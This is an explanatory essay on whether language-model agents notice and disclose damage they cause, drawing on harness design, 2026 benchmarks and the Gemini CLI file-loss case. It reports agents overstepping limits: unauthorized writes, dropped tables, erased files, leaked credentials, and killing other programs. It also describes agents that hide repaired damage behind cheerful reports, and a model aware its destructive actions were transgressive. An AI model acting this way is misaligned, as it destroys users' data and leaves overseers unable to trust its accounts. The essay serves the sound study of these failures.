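# Whether Language-Model Agents Notice the Damage Their Own Actions Cause

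## What an agent can see after it acts

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing the next action with that result in view. Programmers use agents to edit code, install software, change databases and run commands on real machines, and the agents sometimes damage things nobody asked them to touch. Whether an agent notices the damage depends first on what it can see after it acts, which is surprisingly little.

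### One command, from request to result

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To open a file or start a program, it relies on other software, which engineers call the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external execution system around the model, which determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and in what form results come back.

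Take an invented case. A small online shop keeps its customer records in a database. The owner asks an agent to split the single address field into street, city and postcode. The agent writes a migration, which is a script that changes the structure of a database and moves the existing data into the new form:

```
psql shop -c "ALTER TABLE customers ADD street text, ADD city text, ADD postcode text"
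psql shop -f split_addresses.sql
psql shop -c "DROP TABLE customers_tmp"
echo "Migration complete"
```

The first line adds three empty columns and the second fills them. The third deletes `customers_tmp`, a table whose name made it look like a leftover from an earlier job. The fourth prints a message. The agent does not know that a scheduled job reads `customers_tmp` at two o'clock every night to print the next day's shipping labels.

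To run the script, the model writes a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run something outside the model. Here the tool is a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and the request is `bash migrate.sh`. The developer's application then runs the command in its own shell process and sends back the output, according to *Bash tool*, Anthropic's documentation page for the Claude models' shell tool.

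A shell command returns a number called an exit code and can write text to two streams, standard output (stdout) for ordinary output and standard error (stderr), normally for error messages. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, from the manual for the widely used Bash shell, gives the convention that zero means success and any number from 1 to 255 means failure, so that different failures can have different codes. Code 127 means that the shell could not find the command, and 126 means that it found the command but could not execute it. If signal number N kills the program, the code is 128 + N.

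For a script, Bash ordinarily returns the exit code of the last command it executed. In the shop's case that is the `echo` line, which will succeed whatever happened above it. Had the third line failed, an error message would have appeared among the output and the script would still have ended with code zero. (Script authors can tell Bash to stop at the first error. This script contains no such instruction.)

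As it happens, nothing fails. The harness collects this:

```
ALTER TABLE
UPDATE 4812
DROP TABLE
Migration complete
```

The error stream is empty and the exit code is zero. The harness returns this result to the model as an observation. It goes into the context, which is everything the model can read when it produces its next step: its instructions, the owner's request, and the earlier tool calls and their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness appends the tool's output to the existing prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. In the shop, the agent might truthfully report, "The address field is now split into street, city and postcode for all 4,812 customers."

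### The harness shapes the observation

Two harnesses can run the same command and give the model different results. OpenAI's current guide, *Shell*, tells developers to capture stdout, stderr and the outcome, and to preserve the output of commands with non-zero exit codes so that the model can reason about recovery. A Microsoft sample for the same interface has separate fields for the two streams and an explicit exit code of zero. An older OpenAI sample adds a line such as "Command failed with exit code 1" only when the code is not zero.

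Anthropic's minimal sample merges the two streams into one text and does not pass on the exit code. Suppose that the agent checks for a backup with `test -f backup.sql` before deleting anything. This command prints nothing and gives its result only as an exit code, which is zero if the file exists and one if it does not. Under the sample code, the model gets an empty string in both cases. It also cannot retrieve the exit code in a later tool call. Bash keeps the last exit code in the variable `$?`, but the sample harness runs its own `echo` after each command to mark where the output ends, and this overwrites the variable. The model has to run the check and print the exit code in the same call, with `test -f backup.sql; echo $?`.

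Sample code is a starting point, and Anthropic also tells developers to set an error flag on failed calls, but developers have to write the code that sets it. They also have to write the code that shortens long output. The page suggests cutting it after the first 100 lines and adding a note with the total number of lines. If the migration printed a line per customer and a warning on line 3,000, the agent could learn from the note that there was more output, but not that it included a warning.

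An agent's ability to notice damage depends on both its model and its harness, so asking whether a given model notices damage is a little misleading. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats the harness as the layer that determines which observations reach the model, and argues that this is why changing the harness can improve an agent's performance when the model stays the same.

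### What no tool reports

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that a model can neither perceive nor alter its environment without a tool interface. But an action can change much more than the agent sees afterward. One short command can change thousands of files, and the agent then sees only what the command prints. The agent won't see any other changes until it reads them with a tool.

In the shop example, the context contains the model's command to delete the `customers_tmp` table and the line `DROP TABLE`, which confirmed the deletion. It doesn't mention the shipping labels, so the agent has no record of the consequence.

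The agent would not have had a schedule of nightly jobs at the start, either. Bolin doesn't include one in his list of what Codex puts into the prompt before the user's first request. The list covers general instructions, tool descriptions, a message on file permissions and network access, any instructions the user has saved, and a short description of the environment that gives the current directory and the user's shell. If the permissions or the directory change during the conversation, the harness adds a message about it, so the agent learns of those changes without having to look.

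The agent could find the job with one command, either by listing the scheduled jobs or by searching the shop's code for the name `customers_tmp`. After the script has run, the agent could also do a read-back, a read that follows a write to check what the write did. But the ordinary loop doesn't call for any of these checks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness loop with six phases: set up the prompt and tools, assemble the context, query the model, route its output, collect the tool result, and check whether the context has grown too long. None of these phases compares the environment before and after the action. The model determines when the loop ends by delivering its answer.

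Some designs take the choice away from the model. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which adapts the coding agent's loop to robots, allows only one tool call per turn because physical actions and their consequences are hard to predict, and it does not leave evaluation to the model's discretion. *What makes a harness a harness* likewise lists a verifier, which checks whether the agent really accomplished the task, as part of a harness. However, checking that a task is done is a different problem from noticing damage. In the shop, a verifier would confirm that the three columns were filled but would not check the labels, because nobody gave it that task.

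A human administrator who ran the same script would see the same four lines, but would still be there to learn of the failure when the warehouse phoned the next morning. The agent's turn ended with its message to the owner, so it learns of the failure only if a person or another program adds that information to its context.

### Five links between damage and disclosure

For the owner to learn of the damage from the agent, five things have to happen, each depending on the one before.

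1. **The damage leaves a trace.** A trace is anything that a later read could pick up. The missing table leaves one immediately, since the list of tables is now shorter. The broken job leaves a clearer one, an error in its log, but only after two in the morning. Some damage leaves next to nothing. If the script had overwritten correct postcodes with plausible wrong ones, and no older copy existed, the database would look perfectly healthy.

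2. **The trace enters the context.** The agent reads the job's log, or the owner pastes the error into the conversation. A log that sits on the disk unread does no good, and neither does an error message in the part of the output that the harness cut off.

3. **The agent reads the trace as a problem.** The log contains the line `ERROR: relation "customers_tmp" does not exist`, followed by "0 labels printed". An agent skimming the log for something else may pass over both as noise. If the log contained only the second line, the agent might reasonably conclude that there had been no orders.

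4. **The agent connects the problem with its own action.** It has to put the error together with the third line of its own script. An agent that fails here may treat the error as an old bug in the label job and "repair" it, say by creating an empty `customers_tmp`, which silences the error and still prints no labels. The connection is also harder to make once the script has dropped out of the context. In long sessions many harnesses replace earlier material with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction, and the summary may not mention the deletion.

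5. **The agent says so.** It tells the owner, without waiting for a question, that it deleted a table the label job needs and that the labels will not print until someone restores it. It could also write that the migration is complete and that it has fixed a fault in the label job along the way. An owner reading that would probably be grateful.

Detection occurs when the agent registers, in its reasoning, words or actions, that something has gone wrong. Disclosure is telling the user what went wrong without being asked. An agent can detect damage without disclosing it, for example if it finds the error and restores the table from a backup but never tells the user.

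"Notice" here refers to an agent's behaviour. An agent notices the missing table if it goes back to inspect it, changes its plan because of it, or writes that the deletion was a mistake. The labels do not depend on whether the agent experiences anything when it does this.

Because each link depends on the earlier ones, the chance that the owner hears of the damage by this route is the product of five conditional probabilities. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each link has a 90 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so an agent that is fairly good at every step would still leave the owner uninformed in about two cases out of five.

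The owner cannot tell from an agent's cheerful message whether the agent never looked at the log or understood it and kept quiet, because the message can be the same in both cases. The two failures need different remedies. A tool that lists every table a script has changed or removed would help only the agent that never looked.

An agent can help expose damage it hasn't noticed by ending with a list of everything it changed, including "deleted `customers_tmp`, which appeared to be unused". The owner, who knows what the table is for, can then spot the problem before two in the morning. This works only if there is an owner who reads the list in time.

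### Work that nobody is watching

A person who approves each command can supply information the agent lacks. The shop's owner might see `DROP TABLE customers_tmp` and stop it. Developers increasingly build agents to work without such a person. Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, the product page for a model released in June 2026, says the model can work for days at a time in a harness and advertises complex work with minimal oversight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check.

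A thirty-hour session always includes 2 a.m., so the label job would run and fail while the agent was still working, and the agent could find the error. By then, though, the deletion might be hundreds of tool calls back, and the agent might have built a good deal on top of the altered database. The owner sees little of this as it happens and may rely on the final message, which the agent writes from whatever its context contains at that point.

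Anyone who leaves an agent alone with a database overnight needs to know whether the agent will find out if it damages something during an ordinary task, and whether it will then tell the person it is working for.

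## What counts as collateral damage and how often it happens

Most benchmarks check only whether the agent did what the user asked, so they would have passed the shop's agent. To measure damage, researchers need a definition that a program can apply to everything the agent changed.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) offers one. It introduces SABench, a benchmark of office tasks, and defines collateral damage as a difference between two sets:

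```
CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)
```

A write is any tool call that changes something, and W is the set of successful writes in a run. A write in W counts as collateral damage if it falls outside the authorization boundary, which consists of the writes that the user's request authorizes (A_explicit) and a few bookkeeping writes that come with them (A_implicit).

In the shop, the owner's request covers every write except the one that dropped the table, so only that write counts as damage. The calculation leaves out the missing labels because they are a result of a write, not a write themselves. It would also leave out a deletion that the agent tried and failed to make.

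SABench describes each write by its tool, action, target, the fields it changed and whether anyone outside the workspace can see the result. The only rule in A_implicit lets an agent mark an email as read without explicit permission if it also does something else with that email, such as replying to it. Every change to a calendar or a support ticket needs explicit permission.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Thursday's meeting and the agent cancels the whole weekly series. A check that tests only whether Thursday's meeting is gone would pass. But the user authorized cancelling only that one meeting, so the formula flags the agent's write as collateral damage, and few people would disagree.

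Notifying guests is harder to classify. If a user asks the agent to reschedule a review that includes partners from another company, SABench counts sending them new invitations as damage. But partners who aren't told will turn up at the wrong time, and a good human assistant would probably tell them, or at least offer to. *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges this and treats its definition of damage as an explicit default that others can inspect, which need not match what a thoughtful assistant would do. The strict rule is defensible because nobody can unsend an invitation and the user may have wanted to call the partners first, but another benchmark could reasonably choose a different rule.

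People don't always agree on which writes count as collateral damage. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes from SABench without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six, the majority allowed a write that SABench had flagged, so the benchmark is a little stricter than the annotators. They reached no clear majority on the remaining 28 writes.

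Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing build and the agent deletes the build cache, a store of intermediate files that the build tool recreates on its next run. Under a literal reading of the formula, this is collateral damage. A benchmark designer might add the deletion to A_implicit for that task, much as SABench allows an agent to mark an email as read. Allowing the deletion is safe only if the tool does recreate the cache and nobody has stored the only copy of a file there.

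Once the build tool has recreated the deleted cache files, comparing the disk before and after finds nothing missing, but the record of the agent's tool calls still contains the deletion. SABench uses that record, so it catches changes even if they were later reversed.

### Unauthorized, harmful or malicious

The formula measures whether the agent kept to its permissions, not whether it caused harm. Deleting the cache may be unauthorized but harmless. If the shop's owner had told the agent to drop `customers_tmp`, the labels would still have failed, but the deletion would have been authorized and so would not have been collateral damage. An agent can often notice from the request alone that it has exceeded its permissions, but to notice harm it needs to know what else depends on the thing it changed.

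Collateral damage also differs from misuse, in which a user asks for something harmful, and from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, also distinguish it from lack of ability, since an agent can complete a task competently and still exceed its authority. Their definition is close to SABench's, except that it also covers unauthorized reading of sensitive places, such as a folder of login keys. SABench would not count such reading, because it changes nothing.

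### What SABench found

SABench has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each containing a trap. For example, the user might ask the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two with that subject, or to answer a customer's complaint when the agent might be tempted to comment on a linked internal ticket too. Eleven models attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. A program then replayed each run's writes on the starting data, checked whether the result met the user's goal, and separately compared the writes with the authorization boundary.

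Checks of this kind go back to AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark of 750 tasks in simulated versions of everyday applications such as Gmail and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld tests the final database state against hand-written assertions, all of which must hold if the agent completed the task correctly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* calls AppWorld its closest predecessor because those tests also look for unexpected modifications. SABench adds a separate authorization score, which makes it possible to count runs in which an agent completed the task but exceeded its authorization.

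The agents met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2 percent. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized write.

The 12.8 percent figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous and the agent is supposed to ask a question before it writes anything. These tasks have no goal for the agent to miss, so all 495 runs on them count as having met the goal. These runs include 192 of the 252 that make up the 12.8 percent. Without them, the figure falls to 4.1 percent, or 60 of 1,477 runs, with a 95 percent interval from 2.2 to 6.4. The 4.1 percent figure is a better measure of how often an agent does a clearly specified job and also does something extra.

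The clear tasks also produced 239 runs that missed the goal, and in 85 of these, more than a third, the agent made an unauthorized write. Replying to the wrong email, for example, both misses the goal and makes an unauthorized write. In SABench, damage was much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. An owner is also more likely to check for damage after a failure, so people will tend to miss the rarer damage from successful runs.

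Damage rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized writes in 5.5 percent of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9 percent. Ability doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, at 88.1 and 87.6 percent, but had damage rates of 7.5 and 23.9 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution also led it to stop and ask an unnecessary question in 17.3 percent of runs on clear tasks, more than any other model.

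All the models had instructions to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous runs they wrote something before asking. When the researchers gave three models a firmer instruction, to stop and ask before any external write or any write to a target the user hadn't named, unauthorized writes fell by 52 to 71 percent on a subset of 115 tasks. The models also met the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often, and they still overstepped in 5 to 12 percent of runs.

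How much of this counts as damage depends on the policy. If the policy counts only writes visible outside the workspace, the overall rate halves to 7.6 percent. If it allows an agent to do anything to an object it already had permission to change, the rate is 13.3 percent. The large differences between models remain under either policy.

### The agents had the information

The shop's agent had no schedule of nightly jobs, but SABench gave each agent the full starting state along with the request. Both of Alice's emails, and any linked tickets and outside guests, were in the context before the agent made its first tool call. Missing information therefore cannot explain these errors. An agent may have overlooked a detail in its context, seen the second email and guessed, or considered an extra comment helpful. Such mistakes would probably be more common in a real office, where an agent would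 have to search for the second email.

SABench doesn't measure whether an agent notices what it has done, because the scoring program never reads the agent's messages. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models also commented on the linked internal ticket. An agent that then told the user about the comment and offered to remove it would get the same verdict as one that didn't mention it.

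Noticing the damage would also take an unusual form in that task. The agent wrote the comment in a tool call, so the evidence of the damage is in its context from the start. But the agent may not register that nobody asked for the comment, and better logs would not help it do so.

### Coding agents

SABench covers office work, but agents with a shell can do more damage with less effort. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 150 shell-scripting tasks. Each task has two tests that the agent never sees, one for whether it completed the task and one for a particular harm.

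In one task, the user wants a script that appends `file2.txt` to `file1.txt`, renumbers the lines, and doesn't append the same content again if it is run twice. One solution emptied `file2.txt` after the merge. This prevents a second merge, but it also erases the contents of a file that the user never asked anyone to change.

On average, the agents completed 95.1 percent of the tasks. In 58.2 percent of all runs they completed the task but caused the harm, which Chen and colleagues call "harmful success," and in 37.0 percent they completed it without causing the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of harmful success, at 72.0 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, at 50.7 percent.

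Chen and colleagues selected these tasks because they had led to harm, so the results don't show that coding agents do harm in most ordinary jobs. They began with 200 ordinary tasks and had one model rewrite each request slightly, making it vaguer or giving the agent more discretion. Another model then attempted the rewritten task. If no harm followed, the first model revised the request, making up to five proposals in all. The researchers kept only the 1,046 cases in which the agent both completed the task and did the damage, then took the 150 that scored highest for quality.

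In the same work, the first rewrite was enough only 16.1 percent of the time with one rewriting model and 21.1 percent with the other, and even those rewrites were attempts to provoke harm. The main result does show that the traps carry over to stronger models, since the four agents tested were more capable than the models used to build the benchmark and had no part in building it.

Harmful success only partly overlaps with collateral damage. Another task asks for a text-search script, and the harm is that the finished script will execute a search term as a shell command. This serious security hole is in the file the user requested, so the agent has made no unauthorized write. The harm tests also check only the final state, so an agent that opened a file to every user and later restored its permissions would pass.

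### Why the rates disagree

Other benchmarks from 2026 give further figures, and the differences between them say a good deal about what produces damage.

How often an agent oversteps depends on whether its limits are stated and on the software that runs it. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of scenarios that were identical except for a passage setting out what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped 17.1 percent of the time without the passage and never with it. Across their benchmark, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 percent of runs depending on the agent software around it. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing.

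How precisely a request names its target matters even more. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine operations work, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, and varied how precisely the request identified the thing to change. In runs where the agent acted, it acted on a wrong target 9.6 percent of the time when the request named the target exactly and 75.1 percent of the time when the request was vaguest. Signs of danger had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would spread through a shared or production system.

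Ji and colleagues' main figure also depends heavily on which runs are counted. They report that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent did something crossed a boundary, depending on the agent. The range falls to 27.0 to 46.3 percent when all runs are counted.

*SNARE* (2026) generates scenarios designed to elicit overstepping and found it in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs. In one example, the user asks only for a database migration, and all four of the agents shown leak production credentials. In every case in *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent needs something that a running program already holds, such as GPU memory, and has enough privileges to stop that program. In 44.5 percent of runs across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and the other program failed its health check.

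The published rates run from about 4 percent to 58 percent, and much of the spread comes from how researchers chose the tasks and what they counted. None of these benchmarks randomly samples the work that people give to agents. Even SABench's 4.1 percent comes from tasks that each contain a trap. The benchmarks are useful for comparing models and finding which conditions make damage more likely, but the shop's owner can't use them to estimate how likely damage is in everyday work.

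### Why incident reports cannot supply a rate

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and 2026, with duplicates merged, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 92 of them, something went wrong without any attacker. This category is the closest to collateral damage, though it also includes cases such as failures of self-driving vehicles. Real harm followed in 87 of the 92.

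Failures that hurt nobody rarely become public, so it would be a mistake to infer that 95 percent of such failures cause harm. Calculating a rate would also require the number of times agents did similar work, including the times when nothing happened, and no registry has that.

The mix of sources distorts the totals too. In the registry's main group, 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24 percent involved real harm. Many of the rest are security researchers' reports of weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten most frequent sources, the share rose to 40 percent, although nothing about the agents had changed. They say plainly that their counts cannot estimate how often agents fail. (They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.)

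Incident registries are also incomplete evidence on whether agents notice damage, because an incident is recorded only after someone discovers it. Damage that neither the agent nor its user ever noticed is missing from the registries.

The registry can show which kinds of failure the tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Every case involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong table on its own initiative.

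### Newer models

None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models in SABench are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest in VeriHarm-Bench are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The evidence on newer models comes from their developers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. OpenAI also tested whether models exceed their intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The system card cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. A hard task that encourages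 a model to exceed its scope is also rather different from an easy one involving two emails with the same name.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a predecessor of the current Mythos model, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses, which examine activity inside the model, indicate that the model is aware the actions are transgressive as it takes them. If that is right, some damage happens even though the agent notices what it is doing wrong, and showing it more of what it changed would not be enough to prevent that damage.

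## When an agent's picture of the environment is wrong

The shop's agent dropped `customers_tmp` because its name made it look like a leftover. The command worked as the agent intended, but the agent had misunderstood the database.

The actual state of an environment is the real condition of its files, databases and services. The believed state is the condition that the agent's words and actions imply they are in. A nightly job read the shop's table, but in the agent's believed state nothing did. An observer can infer the believed state without looking inside the model. For example, an agent that copies a file to `/backup` is treating `/backup` as a place that exists. When an agent's words and actions disagree, the actions are the better guide because they cause the damage. An agent might, for instance, write that it ought to confirm a backup and then delete the original without confirming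 anything.

An ordinary command can be dangerous when the agent's picture of the environment is wrong. For example, `rm *.log` deletes every log file in the current directory. If the agent thinks it is in its own scratch folder but is actually in the folder with the shop's payment logs, running this command to tidy up could well be disastrous.

### Predicting, looking and revising

Some gap between an agent's picture of its environment and the environment itself is unavoidable, because the agent can observe only part of the environment at any moment. This condition is called partial observability. An agent working on a server, for example, has only the output of its earlier commands to go on, and that output may be out of date.

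Agents often receive incomplete information with no sign that anything is missing. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how agents fail in five simulated environments, including a medical records system. The system's tool for fetching a patient's records returned only some of them by default, and the agents often proceeded as if they had them all. With each of three models, at least 90 percent of the failed medical tasks failed because the agent did not find all the data it needed. Song and colleagues then changed the tool to also report how many records existed and how many the agent had fetched. After this and other changes, GPT-4.1's failures of this kind fell from ten to none, although four runs now failed because they reached the length limit.

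To keep its picture current, an agent has to predict what an action will do, read the observation that comes back, and revise the prediction where the two disagree:

```
predicted = predict(believed, action)
believed  = revise(predicted, observation)
```

If the agent skips the second line, the prediction becomes the new believed state and the next prediction starts from it. One error then carries into every later step that depends on it.

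A language model's picture of the environment is spread across its context, in tool results, the user's request and its own earlier remarks, rather than stored in a single variable. A remark such as "I've created the folder" may be only a prediction, but it reads just like a report, and the model may build on it many steps later.

Sometimes the agent has no evidence with which to correct its picture, because a tool call was a silent failure, one that goes wrong without returning an error. At other times the evidence is in the observation and the agent doesn't use it. Either way, the risk grows with the length of the session. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in a hundred doesn't do what the agent predicts, and that the agent never checks. The chance that every prediction was right after n commands is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 percent after ten, 37 percent after a hundred and 5 percent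 after three hundred. The real odds could be worse, because a command based on a false picture is more likely to go wrong.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a single failed command apparently gave Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line, a wrong picture of its environment while Anuraag Gupta was trying it out. Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and calls himself a curious product manager rather than a developer, according to a Mashable report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss of his files to 21 July.

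Gupta had a folder of earlier coding experiments. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent revised its plan well at first. It recognized that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed to create the new folder and then move the files.

The agent then ran `mkdir` to create a folder next to the one it was in. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) relates Gupta's account that this command failed and the agent did not notice. The agent next ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder and the two dots stand for the folder above.

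Gupta attributes the loss to the Windows `move` command, which renames a file to the destination's name when the destination doesn't exist. Each file would then take the same name and overwrite the one before. The table shows this for a hypothetical folder of three files, `notes.txt`, `app.py` and `data.csv`. It shortens the new folder's name to `project` and writes out the single `move *` as the separate moves that Gupta believes it became.

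| Command | Believed state | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir ..\project` | An empty folder called `project` exists one level up. | There is no such folder. All three files are where they were. |
| `move notes.txt ..\project` | `project` contains `notes.txt`. | `notes.txt` is now a file called `project`, one level up. Its contents are intact. |
| `move app.py ..\project` | `project` contains two files. | The file called `project` now has the contents of `app.py`. The contents of `notes.txt` are gone. |
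| `move data.csv ..\project` | `project` contains all three files. | The file called `project` has the contents of `data.csv`. The other two files are gone. |

Every move in the table would have been correct if the `project` folder had existed. A single `dir ..`, which lists the folder above, would have shown that `project` was missing if the agent had run it right after `mkdir`, before anything was lost. After the first move, the listing would have shown a file where the folder should be, and the agent could still have renamed it back. From the second move on, a listing could only have revealed damage already done.

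It also matters which folder the agent lists. The original folder ends up empty whether the files arrived safely or overwrote one another, so listing it would have seemed to confirm that the move had worked. A check is useful only if its result would be different when the agent's belief is wrong.

The agent may have had a clue that its picture of the environment was wrong. In a Hacker News discussion of the case, copied on the site frontpage, one commenter pointed out that `move *` moves files but not subfolders. The agent therefore found subfolders still in place after a command it expected to move everything, and tried to move them one at a time. If that reading is right, the agent noticed that the result contradicted its prediction but revised its picture only enough to explain the result, without considering whether the destination existed.

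Gupta finally exposed the gap when he looked for his files. LatestLY reports that he searched the desktop, used the file manager and double-checked the path, but found no new folder. The old one was empty. When he asked the agent to put everything back, it tried to move files out of the nonexistent folder. After several failed searches, it wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," and told him that his data was lost.

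The agent admitted this fully, but only after the user had supplied the evidence. Its account was also partly guesswork. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", which suggests that it was inferring the failure from its consequences.

### How well the explanation holds up

Gupta warned readers that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command works and that he had written the technical analysis with the help of AI. He asked experts to correct him, and many people offered corrections.

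Gupta's account of the renaming is correct. He cites Microsoft's documentation for it, but Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't describe this behaviour. The command's built-in help, which CodeProject reproduces, does explain that a user who moves a single file can rename it at the same time. tldr's *move*, a short reference page, states more explicitly that the command renames the file when the target isn't an existing directory. Gupta was probably wrong to place the renamed file in the current folder. The path in the command began with two dots, so the file would have landed one level up.

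The claim that files were overwritten is less certain. According to Microsoft, `move` asks for confirmation before it replaces an existing file, unless it runs from a batch script or the user has turned the prompt off. One commenter suggested that the harness might run its commands from a batch file, which would explain why no prompt appeared. The same commenter objected that `move *` with a missing destination doesn't overwrite anything, because Windows doesn't allow several files to be moved into one. Another commenter contradicted this, insisting that Windows creates the missing folder in that case.

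The outcome also depends on the shell. Windows has an older command shell and a newer one called PowerShell, in which `move` is another name for a different command, `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft's documentation, when `Move-Item` is used to move several files to a folder that doesn't exist, the first file takes the folder's name, the second attempt produces an error, and the other files stay where they were, so nearly everything would have survived. The AI Incident Database calls Gupta's record of the session a PowerShell conversation, but an agent started from PowerShell can still have its commands run in the older shell by the harness.

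The best evidence against Gupta's explanation is a missing leftover. One file should have survived under the name of the folder, and a commenter who went through the command output found no such file. Commenters offered other explanations:

- Gemini CLI confines the agent to its project folder, and this restriction may have blocked `mkdir`.
- The harness may have removed the files from the old folder without ever writing them to the new place.
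- `mkdir` may have worked, and the agent may have moved the files correctly and then searched for them in the wrong folder.

These are guesses, and Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment. It is still unclear where the files went. The reports agree that the agent carried on as if the folder was there, that Gupta couldn't find it, and that the agent couldn't recover the files.

This may be enough for the question of whether agents notice the damage they cause. In most versions, the agent's picture of the environment first becomes wrong at `mkdir`. If the folder did exist and the agent later lost track of it, the error came afterwards. In either case, listing the parent folder would have helped by showing that the folder was missing or where it was.

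The agent might have had trouble getting that listing, though. In its last message, it wrote that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it was moving files to a place it couldn't inspect, at least with its own search tools. A more careful model would have faced the same obstacle, but could have treated it as a reason not to move the files there.

### Losing track when every command works

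In Gupta's account, the problem starts with a failed command, but agents can also lose track of where they are when no command fails. Song and colleagues collected 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 and looked for the first wrong step in each, to separate the original error from its consequences. One category of error is the state-awareness failure, in which the agent is wrong about its own position in the environment.

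In the file-system tasks, the agents often misidentified the shell's current directory and ran file operations in the wrong place. The command `cd` changes the current directory, and a command such as `rm report.txt` acts on whichever directory is current. State-awareness failures made up 23 percent of the file-system failures for GPT-4.1, 29 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 10 percent for o3. These percentages are based on small counts, such as three failures out of thirteen for GPT-4.1.

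GPT-4.1 had no failures of this kind in the other four environments, which covered airline bookings, shop orders, customer records and medical records. This is probably because a call to change a booking has to name the booking. Shell commands depend much more on state that isn't in the command, such as a working directory set by a `cd` twenty steps earlier.

Song and colleagues didn't count errors that an agent corrected before they affected the outcome, so their percentages don't show how often an agent lost its place, noticed and recovered.

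In *Aegis*, Song and colleagues made a small fix, changing the output of `cd` to include the new directory and its contents. The agent can then read its position from the latest result instead of working it out from a long series of moves. Together with their other changes, this reduced GPT-4.1's state-awareness failures from three to one on the same tasks they had used to design the changes.

### When the environment changes by itself

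The agent's picture can also go out of date when something other than the agent changes the environment. In the shop, an employee might rename a database table while the agent is halfway through its migration.

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which conditions change while the agent is working. When a condition specified in the task is met, the simulator alters the environment or takes a tool away, and the agent's original plan stops working. In one example, the agent sets out to buy the cheapest flight, and prices change before it has finished. Some tasks become impossible partway through, and the agent passes those only if it recognizes this and tells the user.

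Claude Opus 4.6 did best, getting 35.39 percent of tasks correct. Even when Hui and colleagues gave three models eight attempts at each task and counted a single success as a pass, the best of them passed fewer than half of the tasks. The benchmark predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current models may well do better.

These scores combine noticing a change with adapting to it, since an agent can spot the change at once and still fail to find a new plan. Hui and colleagues also tested four models on versions of the tasks with the triggers removed, and all four scored higher, so the changes do account for some of the difficulty.

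Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found a dominant failure they call stale-state execution, in which the agent keeps acting on a picture of the environment that is no longer true. It repeats the same tool calls with nearly the same inputs instead of checking the current state. In one run, the agent kept retrying a route after something had blocked it. They don't report how many failed runs followed this pattern.

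The agents may also have been able to see evidence that the environment had changed. While building the benchmark, Hui and colleagues checked that each change disrupted the original plan, for instance by making a tool return an error or by preventing an expected effect. An agent that tries a blocked route three times has therefore probably had three chances to correct its picture of the environment.

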